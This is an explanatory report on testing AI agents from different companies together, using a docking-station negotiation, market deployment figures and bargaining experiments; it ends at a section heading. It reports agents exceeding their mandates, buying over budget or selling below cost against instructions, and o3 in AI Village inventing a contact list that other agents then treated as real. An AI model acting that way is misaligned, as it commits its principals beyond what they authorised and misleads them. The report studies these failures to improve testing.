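# Testing how AI agents from different vendors behave together

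## What joint testing is and where agents already deal with agents

Joint testing is the practice of running two or more AI agents against each other and scoring what they do together. It matters most for agents from different companies, such as a procurement agent that bargains with a supplier's sales agent, or an advertising agency's agent that buys space from a publisher's agent. Each vendor normally tests its own product, but it is much less clear that anyone tests the two together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, lists a "joint evaluation gap" among the failures to expect when agents from different companies deal with each other.

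### Agents, principals and mandates

An agent here is a system built around a large language model (LLM), the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reid and colleagues divide it into three parts. The model plans and reasons about the task. The harness is software that runs the model in a loop. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools such as web access, files or a memory. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent.

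A test result therefore applies to the whole assembly. Two companies can use the same model and still deploy agents that bargain quite differently, because they wrote different instructions and attached different tools. A vendor can also change an agent's behaviour by replacing only the model.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The mandate is the set of limits the principal places on what the agent may commit it to, such as a maximum price or a list of goods it may buy. Some payment systems already build mandates into software. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore of Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, in which a business sets its agent's permitted purchases and spending limit, and the system enforces both when the agent pays. The counterpart agent is the agent on the other side, usually one that someone else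 built and runs. A company can read its own agent's mandate and instructions, but rarely those of the counterpart.

### An example: 500 docking stations

Suppose a company needs 500 laptop docking stations. Its procurement agent may pay at most $120 a unit, and the supplier's sales agent may accept no less than $90. In this example, the limits of the agents' mandates are also the companies' reservation prices, the worst price each company would accept. In practice, an agent's mandate can differ from its company's reservation price. A company might be willing to pay $125 but still tell its agent to stop at $120.

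Any price from $90 to $120 suits both sides, so the bargaining range is $120 − $90 = $30 a unit. For the whole order of 500 units, the surplus is 500 × $30 = $15,000, which a deal divides between the companies. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer gains 500 × (120 − *p*) and the seller gains 500 × (*p* − 90). These gains add up to $15,000 whatever the price, because *p* cancels out.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
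|---|---|---|
| Deal at $95 | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| Deal at $105 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Deal at $118 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Deal at $125 | −$2,500 | $17,500 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 |

The procurement agent violates its mandate if it agrees to pay $125, and its principal would have been better off with no deal. When the agents walk away without a deal, both companies miss the gains they could have made from one.

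The bargaining range is also called the zone of possible agreement. *How MIT students taught AI agents to trade*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a marketplace in which an algorithm looks for this zone before any agents negotiate. It compares what buyers and sellers have posted on price, quantity, timing, location and quality, and opens a negotiation only where they overlap. Ordinary purchasing has no such step. The procurement agent knows about the $120 and the sales agent knows about the $90, so they have to bargain to discover whether a deal is possible.

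Four kinds of test apply to this purchase. A separate test runs the procurement agent alone or against a stand-in seller chosen by the agent's developer. A joint test runs it against the supplier's agent and scores what the two do together. A conformance test checks that one side's software follows the written rules of the protocol the agents use to exchange messages. An interoperability test connects both sides' software and checks that they achieve the intended result, for example that an order for 500 units reaches the seller as an order for 500 units. A pair of agents could pass the conformance and interoperability tests and still settle at $125.

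### How far deployment has gone

Most companies that use agents have not yet connected them to other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents is "rare". Companies own several agents but do not link them. Outward-facing agents mostly read documents or answer customers' questions within strict limits. These findings come from conversations with selected firms, so they give a general picture of the market but no percentages.

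Negotiations with an agent on only one side came earlier. Pactum, a startup that automates supplier negotiations, was working for Walmart by 2023. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*, Pactum said it had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, at an average saving of 3%, on goods such as shopping carts and office supplies. Three years later, Reid and colleagues still describe the supplier side as "currently human" and treat agents on both sides as a near-term extension. They found much the same in freight, where agents from the vendor HappyRobot negotiate rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, and the carriers on the other side are mostly people.

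Newer evidence of procurement with software on both sides comes from Keelvar, whose platform runs purchasing events in which suppliers bid for an order. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, its chief executive, Holland (2026), counts 74 events in December 2025 in which a supplier's bidding agent answered a buyer's agent, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of all events that month. The growth was uneven. Holland also gives a three-month average of 668 such events a month, which means July alone supplied about 70% of the quarter's total.

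These are a vendor's figures for its own platform, and they describe something simpler than the docking-station negotiation. Suppliers encode their pricing rules once, and Keelvar's bidding software applies them to each request and responds to automated feedback. Holland finds the practice growing fastest in categories such as spot freight and packaging reorders, where a price is "a computation, not a judgment call". The figures show that suppliers will let software bid for them, which was in some doubt. But because both agents run on one company's system, the figures are little evidence of how independent agents from two vendors would behave together.

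Advertising comes closer to that. Digiday's *Butler/Till’s first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* (2026) describes a campaign that the media agency Butler/Till ran for a drinks company between December 2025 and January 2026, using two agents from different builders. Butler/Till's agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude, sent a description of the wanted audience to the advertising-technology firm PubMatic. PubMatic's agent returned a selection of ad space, Butler/Till's staff approved it, and Butler/Till's agent confirmed the order. This looks more like ordering from a catalogue than bargaining. The two companies reported an 82% cut in intermediary costs, but Butler/Till would not disclose the budget.

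A sale by the publisher Vox Media in June 2026 seems to have involved more negotiation. Boostr (2026), the vendor of Vox Media's seller agent, announced that the agent had negotiated the budget allocation, the audience and the delivery schedule "with zero manual intervention". But Vox Media's staff accepted the deal and checked it before the campaign began. The announcement does not name the buyer.

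Other firms are at the trial stage:

- Magnite (2026), which sells ad space for publishers, first tried its seller agent in December 2025 with a buyer agent from another vendor, Scope3, and called the whole field "extremely early".
- WPP Media has a prototype buyer agent in testing with Disney, Netflix and four other media companies, according to MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* (2026).
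- TeqBlaze offers publishers a free test environment for a seller agent, and PocketGamer.biz's *Strengthening the sell-side voice in agentic advertising* notes that no deal clears there until a person signs it off.

Very little money moves this way. The Ad Context Protocol and a rival set of protocols from the standards body IAB Tech Lab both aim to give advertising agents a common language. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports the view of Jochen Schlosser, technology chief at the advertising platform Adform, that hardly any spending passes through either. He says buyers want assistance more than autonomy. Schlosser is not neutral, since Adform would have to pay engineers to support both, but the trials above fit his account. There are few of them, and a person approved the deal in those where we know how it closed.

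Payment infrastructure is further along, though a payment is a much narrower task than a negotiation. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reported that Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets agents complete transactions among themselves. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a live pilot with Visa in which a buyer's agent logs in to suppliers' payment portals and pays invoices that the buyer has already approved. The pilot involves no bargaining, and the supplier has no agent of its own, only a portal that recognises the buyer's agent.

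The card networks' own accounts suggest that agents still make only a small share of purchases. Visa's chief executive said in October 2026 that agent commerce "remains very small" beside the rest of the business (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). Visa handled 281 billion transactions in the year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value. Mastercard's chief executive also spoke of "early days" in an earnings call, but said that volumes were rising week on week (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, 2026). The shares in that research probably overstate the traffic between agents, since they include purchases that a shopper's agent makes from an ordinary web shop.

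Joint testing is thus mostly preparation for now. That is a reasonable time to work it out, before companies take the human approver away.

### Who sets the rules

How a company can test a pair of agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

**Singular governance** means that one organisation governs every agent. The docking-station purchase would be an example if the buyer and seller were divisions of the same group and one head office ran both agents.

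**Federated governance** means that several organisations each run their own agents under rules they all accept. The parties may write the rules together, as when a buyer and a supplier bargain under a standing contract, or one party may set them for everyone. Walmart set the rules in October 2026 when it opened a gateway that lets outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini search and buy its products. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart bars these agents from payment card data and can block any that break its rules. Amazon, by contrast, has tried to limit outside shopping agents' access to its platform.

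**Open environments** have no central authority. The procurement agent might find an unknown seller on the web and start negotiating without a contract, and perhaps without any way to verify who the seller is. Reid and colleagues describe distrust as the default in these environments. Participants can still adopt voluntary standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol. Agents from different vendors use it to find each other and hand over work, as *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) explains.

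A company can also misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers may in fact be dealing with their agents, which nobody has assessed. This could happen in freight. The startup Chain sells brokers an agent that negotiates with carriers, largely by email and text, within price limits the broker sets. Its chief revenue officer says in FreightWaves' *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'* that carriers "generally think" they are dealing with the usual broker. If a carrier also used an agent to answer its email, the two agents could negotiate rates without either company knowing that the other was using one.

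Under singular governance, one organisation controls both agents, so it can test them together without anyone else's permission. It can put them in one test environment, read both sets of logs and change whichever agent is at fault. Joint testing is still difficult because of the technical problems that Reid and colleagues describe, such as outcomes that vary between identical runs and costs that rise steeply with the number of agents.

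When the agents belong to different companies, the buyer of the docking stations cannot inspect the sales agent and may not have a copy to test against. Mistakes are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that a company cannot alone reverse a commitment its agent has made to another company; it has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts. Joint testing therefore needs its own methods mainly in federated and open settings. In a federated setting, a shared rulebook can make a joint test a condition of taking part. In an open setting no one can require this, and a company has to prepare its agent for counterparts it has never seen.

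## Why agents that pass their own tests can fail together

### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book, for more than a million dollars, while used copies started at $35.54. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen tracked the listings daily and worked out the two pricing rules behind them.

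Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's observations are the only source for both factors, since The Register (2011), which reported them four days after his post, took them from him.

Each rule is harmless against a fixed price. If the rival keeps its price at $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes again. A developer who tried either program on a list of fixed prices would have seen one sensible adjustment each time.

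Against each other, the two rules never settle. Suppose bordeebook starts at a price *b*. Then profnath moves to 0.9983 × *b*, and bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b*, which is about 1.268 × *b*. Each cycle therefore adds about 26.8%, and after *n* cycles the price is *b* × 1.268ⁿ. To go from $100 to the peak of $23,698,655.93 takes

*n* = ln(236,986.56) ÷ ln(1.2684) ≈ 52 cycles,

or a little over seven weeks at one cycle a day. Eisen's own readings fit this formula. On his second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles from there give $23.7 million. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again about 1.27 times as much.

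Both rules made commercial sense. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy, could rely on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed the extra 27% to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. But neither rule allowed for the other seller also basing its price on its rival's.

### How interaction produces failures

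The booksellers' programs failed because each one's output became the other's input. Separate tests don't include this feedback because the tester fixes the input. When two agents run together, each one's output affects what it next receives from the other, and a small change can grow with every round.

Language models usually pass text to one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A test that puts questions to o3 and marks the answers might catch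 the invention, but the search could only happen after other agents had responded to it. Reid and colleagues say that emergent failures in general often take several rounds to develop, so question-and-answer tests mostly miss them.

Counterparts also send messages that the developer never thought to test. In the example of the 500 docking stations, suppose the procurement agent's developer tested it against a stand-in seller that always cuts its price after three refusals, and the sales agent's developer tested it against a stand-in buyer that always raises its offer after three refusals. Refusing three times would work well in both tests, so both agents would pass. But neither developer would have tested against a counterpart that also held out. Together, the agents could refuse each other until one broke off, and the companies would lose the $15,000 surplus.

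Some failures come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on accurately, but without a departure city. The booking agent mostly serves executives at head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. The paper lists wrong assumptions about other agents among six kinds of failure that arise even where one organisation controls all the agents. Agents from different companies have more opportunities to make such assumptions, since the companies can interpret even a field in a shared order form differently.

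Diverging goals cause trouble even when every agent does exactly what its principal asked. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents that share a daily pool of credit for a paid online service. Each agent does its own task best by using the service freely, so the pool runs out early and all the tasks stall. Testing each agent alone, with the whole pool available to it, would not reveal the problem. The conflict is stronger between a buyer and a seller, who also compete over how to divide the surplus. In larger markets, diverging goals can also lead to collusion and herding.

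Finally, two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so neither corrects the other. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a test with four options per question, random errors would match only a third of the time. Answering test questions is very different from negotiating a contract, but the figure suggests that agreement between two agents is weak evidence that they are right. A company may not know that it has this problem. Reid and colleagues point out that counterparts are likely to use the same few commercial models, and that a company cannot see which one a counterpart uses unless a shared agreement requires disclosure.

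### When separate tests do add up

Separate tests can be enough, under a condition that computer scientists worked out for programs that run at the same time. They call the method assume-guarantee reasoning. For each agent, the developer writes down an assumption about the messages it will receive and a guarantee about the messages it will send. Write A₁ and G₁ for the assumption and guarantee of agent 1, and A₂ and G₂ for those of agent 2. The separate tests have to establish two conditional statements:

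- if A₁ holds, agent 1 delivers G₁
- if A₂ holds, agent 2 delivers G₂.

The results compose when G₁ implies A₂ and G₂ implies A₁, meaning that each agent can handle everything the other might send.

The argument avoids circularity if it runs message by message, even though each guarantee depends on the other. Each agent must keep its guarantee in its next message whenever all the messages it has received met its assumption. The opening message must meet its sender's guarantee without relying on any earlier message. The reply then meets its own sender's guarantee because the opening message was acceptable, and the same reasoning applies to each later message.

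The argument covers guarantees that something bad never happens, such as an offer above the price ceiling, but not guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, two agents might each guarantee to concede after the other does. If neither ever concedes, both guarantees hold, but the agents never reach a deal.

The booksellers' pricing rules do not meet the condition. Suppose profnath's developer assumes that bordeebook will charge at most $1,000. Then profnath's rule guarantees a price of at most $998.30. But given that guarantee, bordeebook's rule can set a price as high as $1,268.43, which violates the assumption. Any other limit above zero fails in the same way, because applying both rules multiplies it by 1.268.

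A price ceiling would have prevented this. If profnath's software had capped its price at $200, bordeebook could never have charged more than $254.12. This kind of guarantee holds whatever the counterpart does. The docking-station buyer can have one too, if its harness blocks the model from accepting any price above $120. But the block only limits the loss, and the agent could still pay $118 for something it could have had for $95.

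For the rest of an agent's behaviour the condition is hard to meet with language models:

- **The assumption is hard to write.** The input is free text, and nobody has a precise description of the messages an agent can handle. Its developer may find out what it was assuming only after a counterpart breaks the assumption.
- **The guarantee is only statistical.** An agent that keeps within its rules in 99% of messages would get through a 40-message negotiation without a breach about 67% of the time, if the breaches were independent. After a breach, the other agent's assumption no longer holds, and its own test results no longer apply.
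- **Nobody can compare the two sides.** Neither company sees the other agent's assumptions and guarantees, and a change of model can alter them.

Testing also has limits in principle. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a language model that can ask a computer to run any program. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and, if it finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent is safe, a tester must know whether the harmless program finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it is then PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays practical as the system grows.

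Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents proven safe on their own can be unsafe in a group. For example, one agent might write code but be unable to run it, while another runs any code it receives but writes none. Connected, they can run anything the first agent writes. This is consistent with assume-guarantee reasoning, because a proof about an agent on its own includes no assumption about the code a partner might send.

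These worst-case results rule out a checker that works for every possible agent, but a developer can still prove something useful about a narrow agent with a short list of permitted actions. For a general agent that reads and writes free text, companies mostly have to rely on testing, and the tests have to include the agent's counterpart.

### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone engineers dealt with a version of this problem decades ago and called it feature interaction. Phone companies kept adding features such as call waiting, call forwarding and call screening. Each worked when engineers tested it alone, but some didn't work correctly together.

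Two features on one phone line could conflict directly. If a customer had both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy, then when a second call arrived during a conversation, call waiting was supposed to alert the customer and the forwarding feature was supposed to send the call elsewhere.

The features could also belong to different customers, which is closer to the case of two companies' agents. Suppose Alice bars her phone from calling Carol's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice rings Bob, she reaches Carol, even though both features are working correctly. Alice's screening checks the number she dialled, on the unstated assumption that she will reach that number, and Bob's forwarding makes that assumption false. If Carol also forwards her calls to Bob, a call can loop, much as the book prices did.

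The number of combinations grew much faster than the number of features. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to check, so 50 features make 1,225 pairs, not counting groups of three. Engineers looked for conflicts on paper before launch and wrote rules about which feature takes priority.

Unlike today's agent developers, telephone engineers worked with features that did the same thing every time and had written specifications they could compare. When two conflicting features ran on one company's network, that company could also impose a rule for which took priority. Agents from different companies usually have no common operator to impose one.

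### Are these just faults of single agents?

A sceptic could blame most of these failures on badly built agents. Eisen remarked that neither bookseller's program had a sanity check on its prices, and a price ceiling in either would have stopped the spiral. o3 should not have invented a contact list, and the booking agent should have asked which airport. If that is right, a company would do better to make its own agent more robust than to arrange joint tests.

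Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many, though not all, of the failures they examine spread or amplify failures of single agents. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents that plan, carry out and criticise a task. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. They also cite work by Cemri and colleagues, who traced only about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents.

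But robust agents still need joint testing, because a developer has to know what other agents send to make an agent robust against it. Also, in some of the failures above, no agent was faulty. Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding both did what their owners ordered, and so did the agents that used up the shared credit. Fixing one agent can also fail to fix the interaction. If profnath's software had set a $200 ceiling, the price of the book would still have climbed to $200 and stayed there, whatever the book was worth.

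A company can check which kind of failure it has by replacing one agent at a time. It reruns the failed case with a different seller but keeps everything else the same, including the task, mandates and instructions. Then it puts the original seller back and replaces the buyer.

| Original pair | Same buyer, new seller | New buyer, same seller | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works | The original buyer |
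| Fails | Works | Fails | The original seller |
| Fails | Works | Works | The pairing |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Something all the runs share, such as the task or a common model, or faults in both agents |

Identical runs can end differently, so developers need to compare failure rates over many runs. If the original pair fails in 30% of runs but only 5% when either agent is replaced, the pairing is the likely source. Replacing only part of an agent can narrow down the cause. If the failure disappears when the developer changes the model but keeps the harness and instructions, the model is probably involved.

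Whether a failure seems to belong to one agent or to the pair depends on which replacement is used in the test. If a seller with a fixed price replaces either bookseller, the prices settle, so the failure seems to belong to the pair. Pairing each bookseller with a copy of itself gives a different result. Two sellers with profnath's rule would lower the price by about 0.3% a cycle, halving it in about 204 cycles, while two with bordeebook's rule would raise it by 61% a cycle. By this test, the runaway rise comes from bordeebook's rule. The results differ because a fixed-price seller doesn't react to its rival's price and a copy does. A company should therefore test with several replacements that resemble the agents it expects to meet.

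The diagnostic also does not show who should fix the problem. In AI Village, the inventions seem to have come from o3, which the operators banned after months of this behaviour. But the four-day search also depended on agents that treated an empty file as evidence, and their developers could have addressed that without waiting for a better o3.

### Same agents, different order

The opposite experiment keeps the agents the same and changes only how they are connected. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated lending committee in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They use "topology" to mean who sees whose output, in what order, and who makes the decision. Reid and colleagues cite the paper for their statement that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system.

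Bajaj and colleagues generated 5,760 loan applications from every combination of a few credit scores, incomes, loan sizes and personal details. Four agents assessed each application in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. All four used the same model and kept the same instructions throughout. In one arrangement, the agents worked in a chain, where each saw the earlier verdicts and the last agent made the decision. In the other, they worked independently and another agent, the judge, combined their verdicts.

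The order of the chain had a large effect on the share of loan applications approved. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. Qwen 2.5 72B, from Alibaba, gave a similar spread over the eight orders tested. The parallel arrangement removed the effect of order, but in it the small model approved 98.3% of all applications and 95% of those with low credit scores.

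Bajaj and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that safety depends on topology and not on the scale or alignment of the models. Scale matters a lot, since the spread across orders shrinks from 59 points in the small model to about 21 in the large ones. The near-universal approval also disappears in the 70B model, as they acknowledge. They never varied alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend), so the experiment cannot show that alignment is unimportant. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The lowest approval rate for the small model is 67% in one place in the main text but 36.4% in the appendix.

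The claim that tests of single agents cannot reveal these failures has another problem. In the large models, the four agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time, which Bajaj and colleagues interpret as later agents deferring to the first. But the first agent in a chain sees only the application. If the rest nearly always follow it, the committee's approval rate is close to what the first agent would have approved alone, and the 21-point spread is mostly a difference between the roles. Testing each role separately should have revealed that difference. Bajaj and colleagues say that the roles' approval rates were much closer when each worked alone, but they give no figures, and it is hard to see how this can be true if later agents nearly always defer to the first. Separate tests would still have missed the deference, which leaves three of the four reviewers with almost no influence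 on the decision.

The experiment also differs from a purchase between two companies. Its agents shared a model and a task, whereas a buyer's and a supplier's agents come from different vendors and serve opposed interests. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the ones companies can deploy now. The method still applies. The docking-station negotiation could go differently depending on whether the buyer or the seller names the first price, so a joint test should run it both ways.

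## What goes wrong when two agents bargain

When one company's agent buys from another's, most failures are of a few kinds. An agent may agree to a price outside the range its company authorized, or pay more than it needed to within that range. The two agents may miss a deal that would have suited both companies. An agent may also start to argue the other side's case, reveal its company's price limit or make false statements. Researchers have produced all of these failures in experiments, and each leaves signs in the negotiation log.

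### A tournament of buyers and sellers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these failures in one experiment. Nine language models bargained over real products, and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. Five came from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Alibaba (Qwen2.5 7B and 14B). Companies can now deploy much stronger models.

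The products were cars, electronic devices and real estate. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's summary of the study, puts the full collection at 100 products, and Zhu and colleagues drew 50 at random for the tournament. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, which was its minimum, and only the buyer knew its budget. The wholesale prices were a language model's estimates. Each pair of agents negotiated over each product five times, with a different budget each time, for up to 30 rounds. For a Toyota Camry, the budgets work out as follows:

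| Budget level | How it is set | Toyota Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 |
| Wholesale | Wholesale price | $21,596 |
| Low | 0.8 × wholesale price | $17,277 |

With the low budget, no price suits both sides, so any deal breaks at least one agent's mandate. This tests whether the agents can walk away. The full design has 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations.

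Zhu and colleagues compared models by the discount from the retail price that buyers negotiated. Overall, o3 was the strongest negotiator and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, whereas with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points.

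To measure the gap in money, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as weak ones. They compared seven pairings on the 39 negotiations that all seven completed. With R1 on both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. Weak buyers facing R1 paid 1% to 2% more than R1 did. Weak sellers facing R1 received 7% to 14% less than R1 did, and GPT-3.5 did worst.

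That 14% is the fall in price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings, and both Gilbert + Tobin and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) call it lost profit. Profit falls by much more, because a seller keeps only what it gets above its cost. A Camry sold at a 6.1% discount brings in about $25,350, or $3,750 above the wholesale price. Cutting that price by 14% leaves the seller only about $200 above wholesale. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the comparison, and the dollar figures are of little use for judging cheap goods.

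### Deals outside the mandate

Buyers in the tournament sometimes exceeded their budgets, and sellers sometimes sold below the wholesale price, although their instructions forbade both. The rates below are shares of all negotiations.

| Model | As buyer, over budget | As seller, below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
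| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk for buyers with tighter budgets. No buyer exceeded the high or retail budget, so all the breaches came from the other three of the five budget levels. The average rate across those three must therefore be five-thirds of the overall rate, or about 4.6% for o3 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gilbert + Tobin report similar rates for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.7% at the mid budget and 20.2% at the low one. Stanford HAI describes a case in which an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that retails at about $1,000, although its buyer had only $500.

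The buyer probably went over budget because the limit was only a sentence in its instructions. The same instructions told it to complete the purchase at the lowest possible price, and the software did not stop it from accepting a price above the budget. Negotiating well does not necessarily keep an agent within budget, since o3, a good negotiator, overspent more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

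Some of the recorded breaches may be misreadings, because the agents bargained in free text and another language model decided whether the buyer's latest message was an acceptance. If agents accept through a binding action, such as a structured message with a price field, a tester can find every breach by comparing two numbers.

Later experiments still find the problem in some newer models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which builds on Zhu and colleagues' work, concludes that exploitative patterns persist in frontier models. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), frontier models acting as sellers sold below cost in up to 38.3% of episodes. A fairly small Qwen model did so in 7.5% of episodes, and in none after training on the task. But in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never made a loss-making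 deal as a seller, whatever its costs. The rate seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up, so a company can't assume that a good general model will keep to its limits.

A hard check in the harness prevents unauthorised agreements better than instructions do. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for individual people, found that a code guard on binding actions removed nearly all such agreements. The joint test should still count the attempts the guard blocks, to measure how often the agent tries to exceed its mandate.

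### Paying too much within the mandate

Some buyers in the tournament kept to their budget but still paid more than the retail price, which both agents knew. This mostly happened with the high budget. The seller asked early on what the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller then made offers near that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay like this, but the other four models did.

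Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within their budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the most generous budgets than at the tightest. Part of that gap exists because tighter budgets force a discount. For example, a buyer that keeps to the mid budget for the Camry has to get at least 10% off. Comparing the high budget with the retail budget would be a fairer test, since neither forces a discount.

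The consultancy Orium describes a more extreme case in its own prototype, where a buyer's agent ordered stock from three supplier agents. When the developer raised the buyer's ceiling from $88 to $94, the agent bid exactly $94 in all four runs. The developer traced this to the sellers, which could only concede or walk away. The agreed prices varied more once a seller could also hold its price, so the buyer's fault was partly due to the sellers' limited options.

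A tester can check for this by changing only the agent's limit. Suppose the docking-station buyer's ceiling rises from $120 to $130 while the seller's minimum stays at $90. An even split would raise the price from $105 to $110, so some increase is normal. If the price rises by the full $10, the agent is probably treating its ceiling as a target.

### Stalled negotiations and lost deals

Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches the 30-round limit with neither an agreement nor an explicit rejection. Typically, the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Deadlock was most common among weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. With the low budget, no acceptable deal existed, so the agents wasted only time and computing. When there is a price both sides could accept, the same behaviour also loses them the gains from a deal.

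Newer models rarely fail to agree when a deal is possible. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over cheap groceries, and every case allowed a price that would benefit both sides. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition. The experiment could not show whether these models would walk away when they should, because it included no such cases.

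Agents that reach a deal can still lose value by taking too long. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) where the seller moved first, agents agreed 99.4% of the time but took an average of 2.99 rounds, compared with 1.50 for an idealised rational pair. They captured 96.1% of the surplus before discounting for delay but only 65.8% after it, while the rational pair kept 92.9%. The size of the loss depends on how quickly the experiment reduces a deal's value. A few extra messages would hardly matter for an order of docking stations, but they could matter for a truck that leaves in an hour.

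Orium's prototype also shows how an agent can walk away from a good deal. Its developer had instructed the buyer to treat a held price as a sign that the supplier had reached its limit. But the buyer also kept a separate trust score for each supplier, which fell by 0.05 every round the supplier's price stayed flat. The score started at 0.9, and the buyer left when it reached 0.2. A supplier that held firm therefore lost the sale after (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.05 = 14 rounds, although a negotiation typically ran to 20. In one batch of 12 runs, the buyer walked away three times. The trust score caused two of those exits, both from the best supplier in the batch.

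This evidence comes from a handful of runs of one prototype, but the fault would be easy to miss. Testing with a stand-in seller that lowers its price every round would never reveal the fault, which an honest seller at its limit would trigger. It appears in the log as an agent leaving the negotiation while the counterpart's latest offer is within the agent's own limit.

### Echoing

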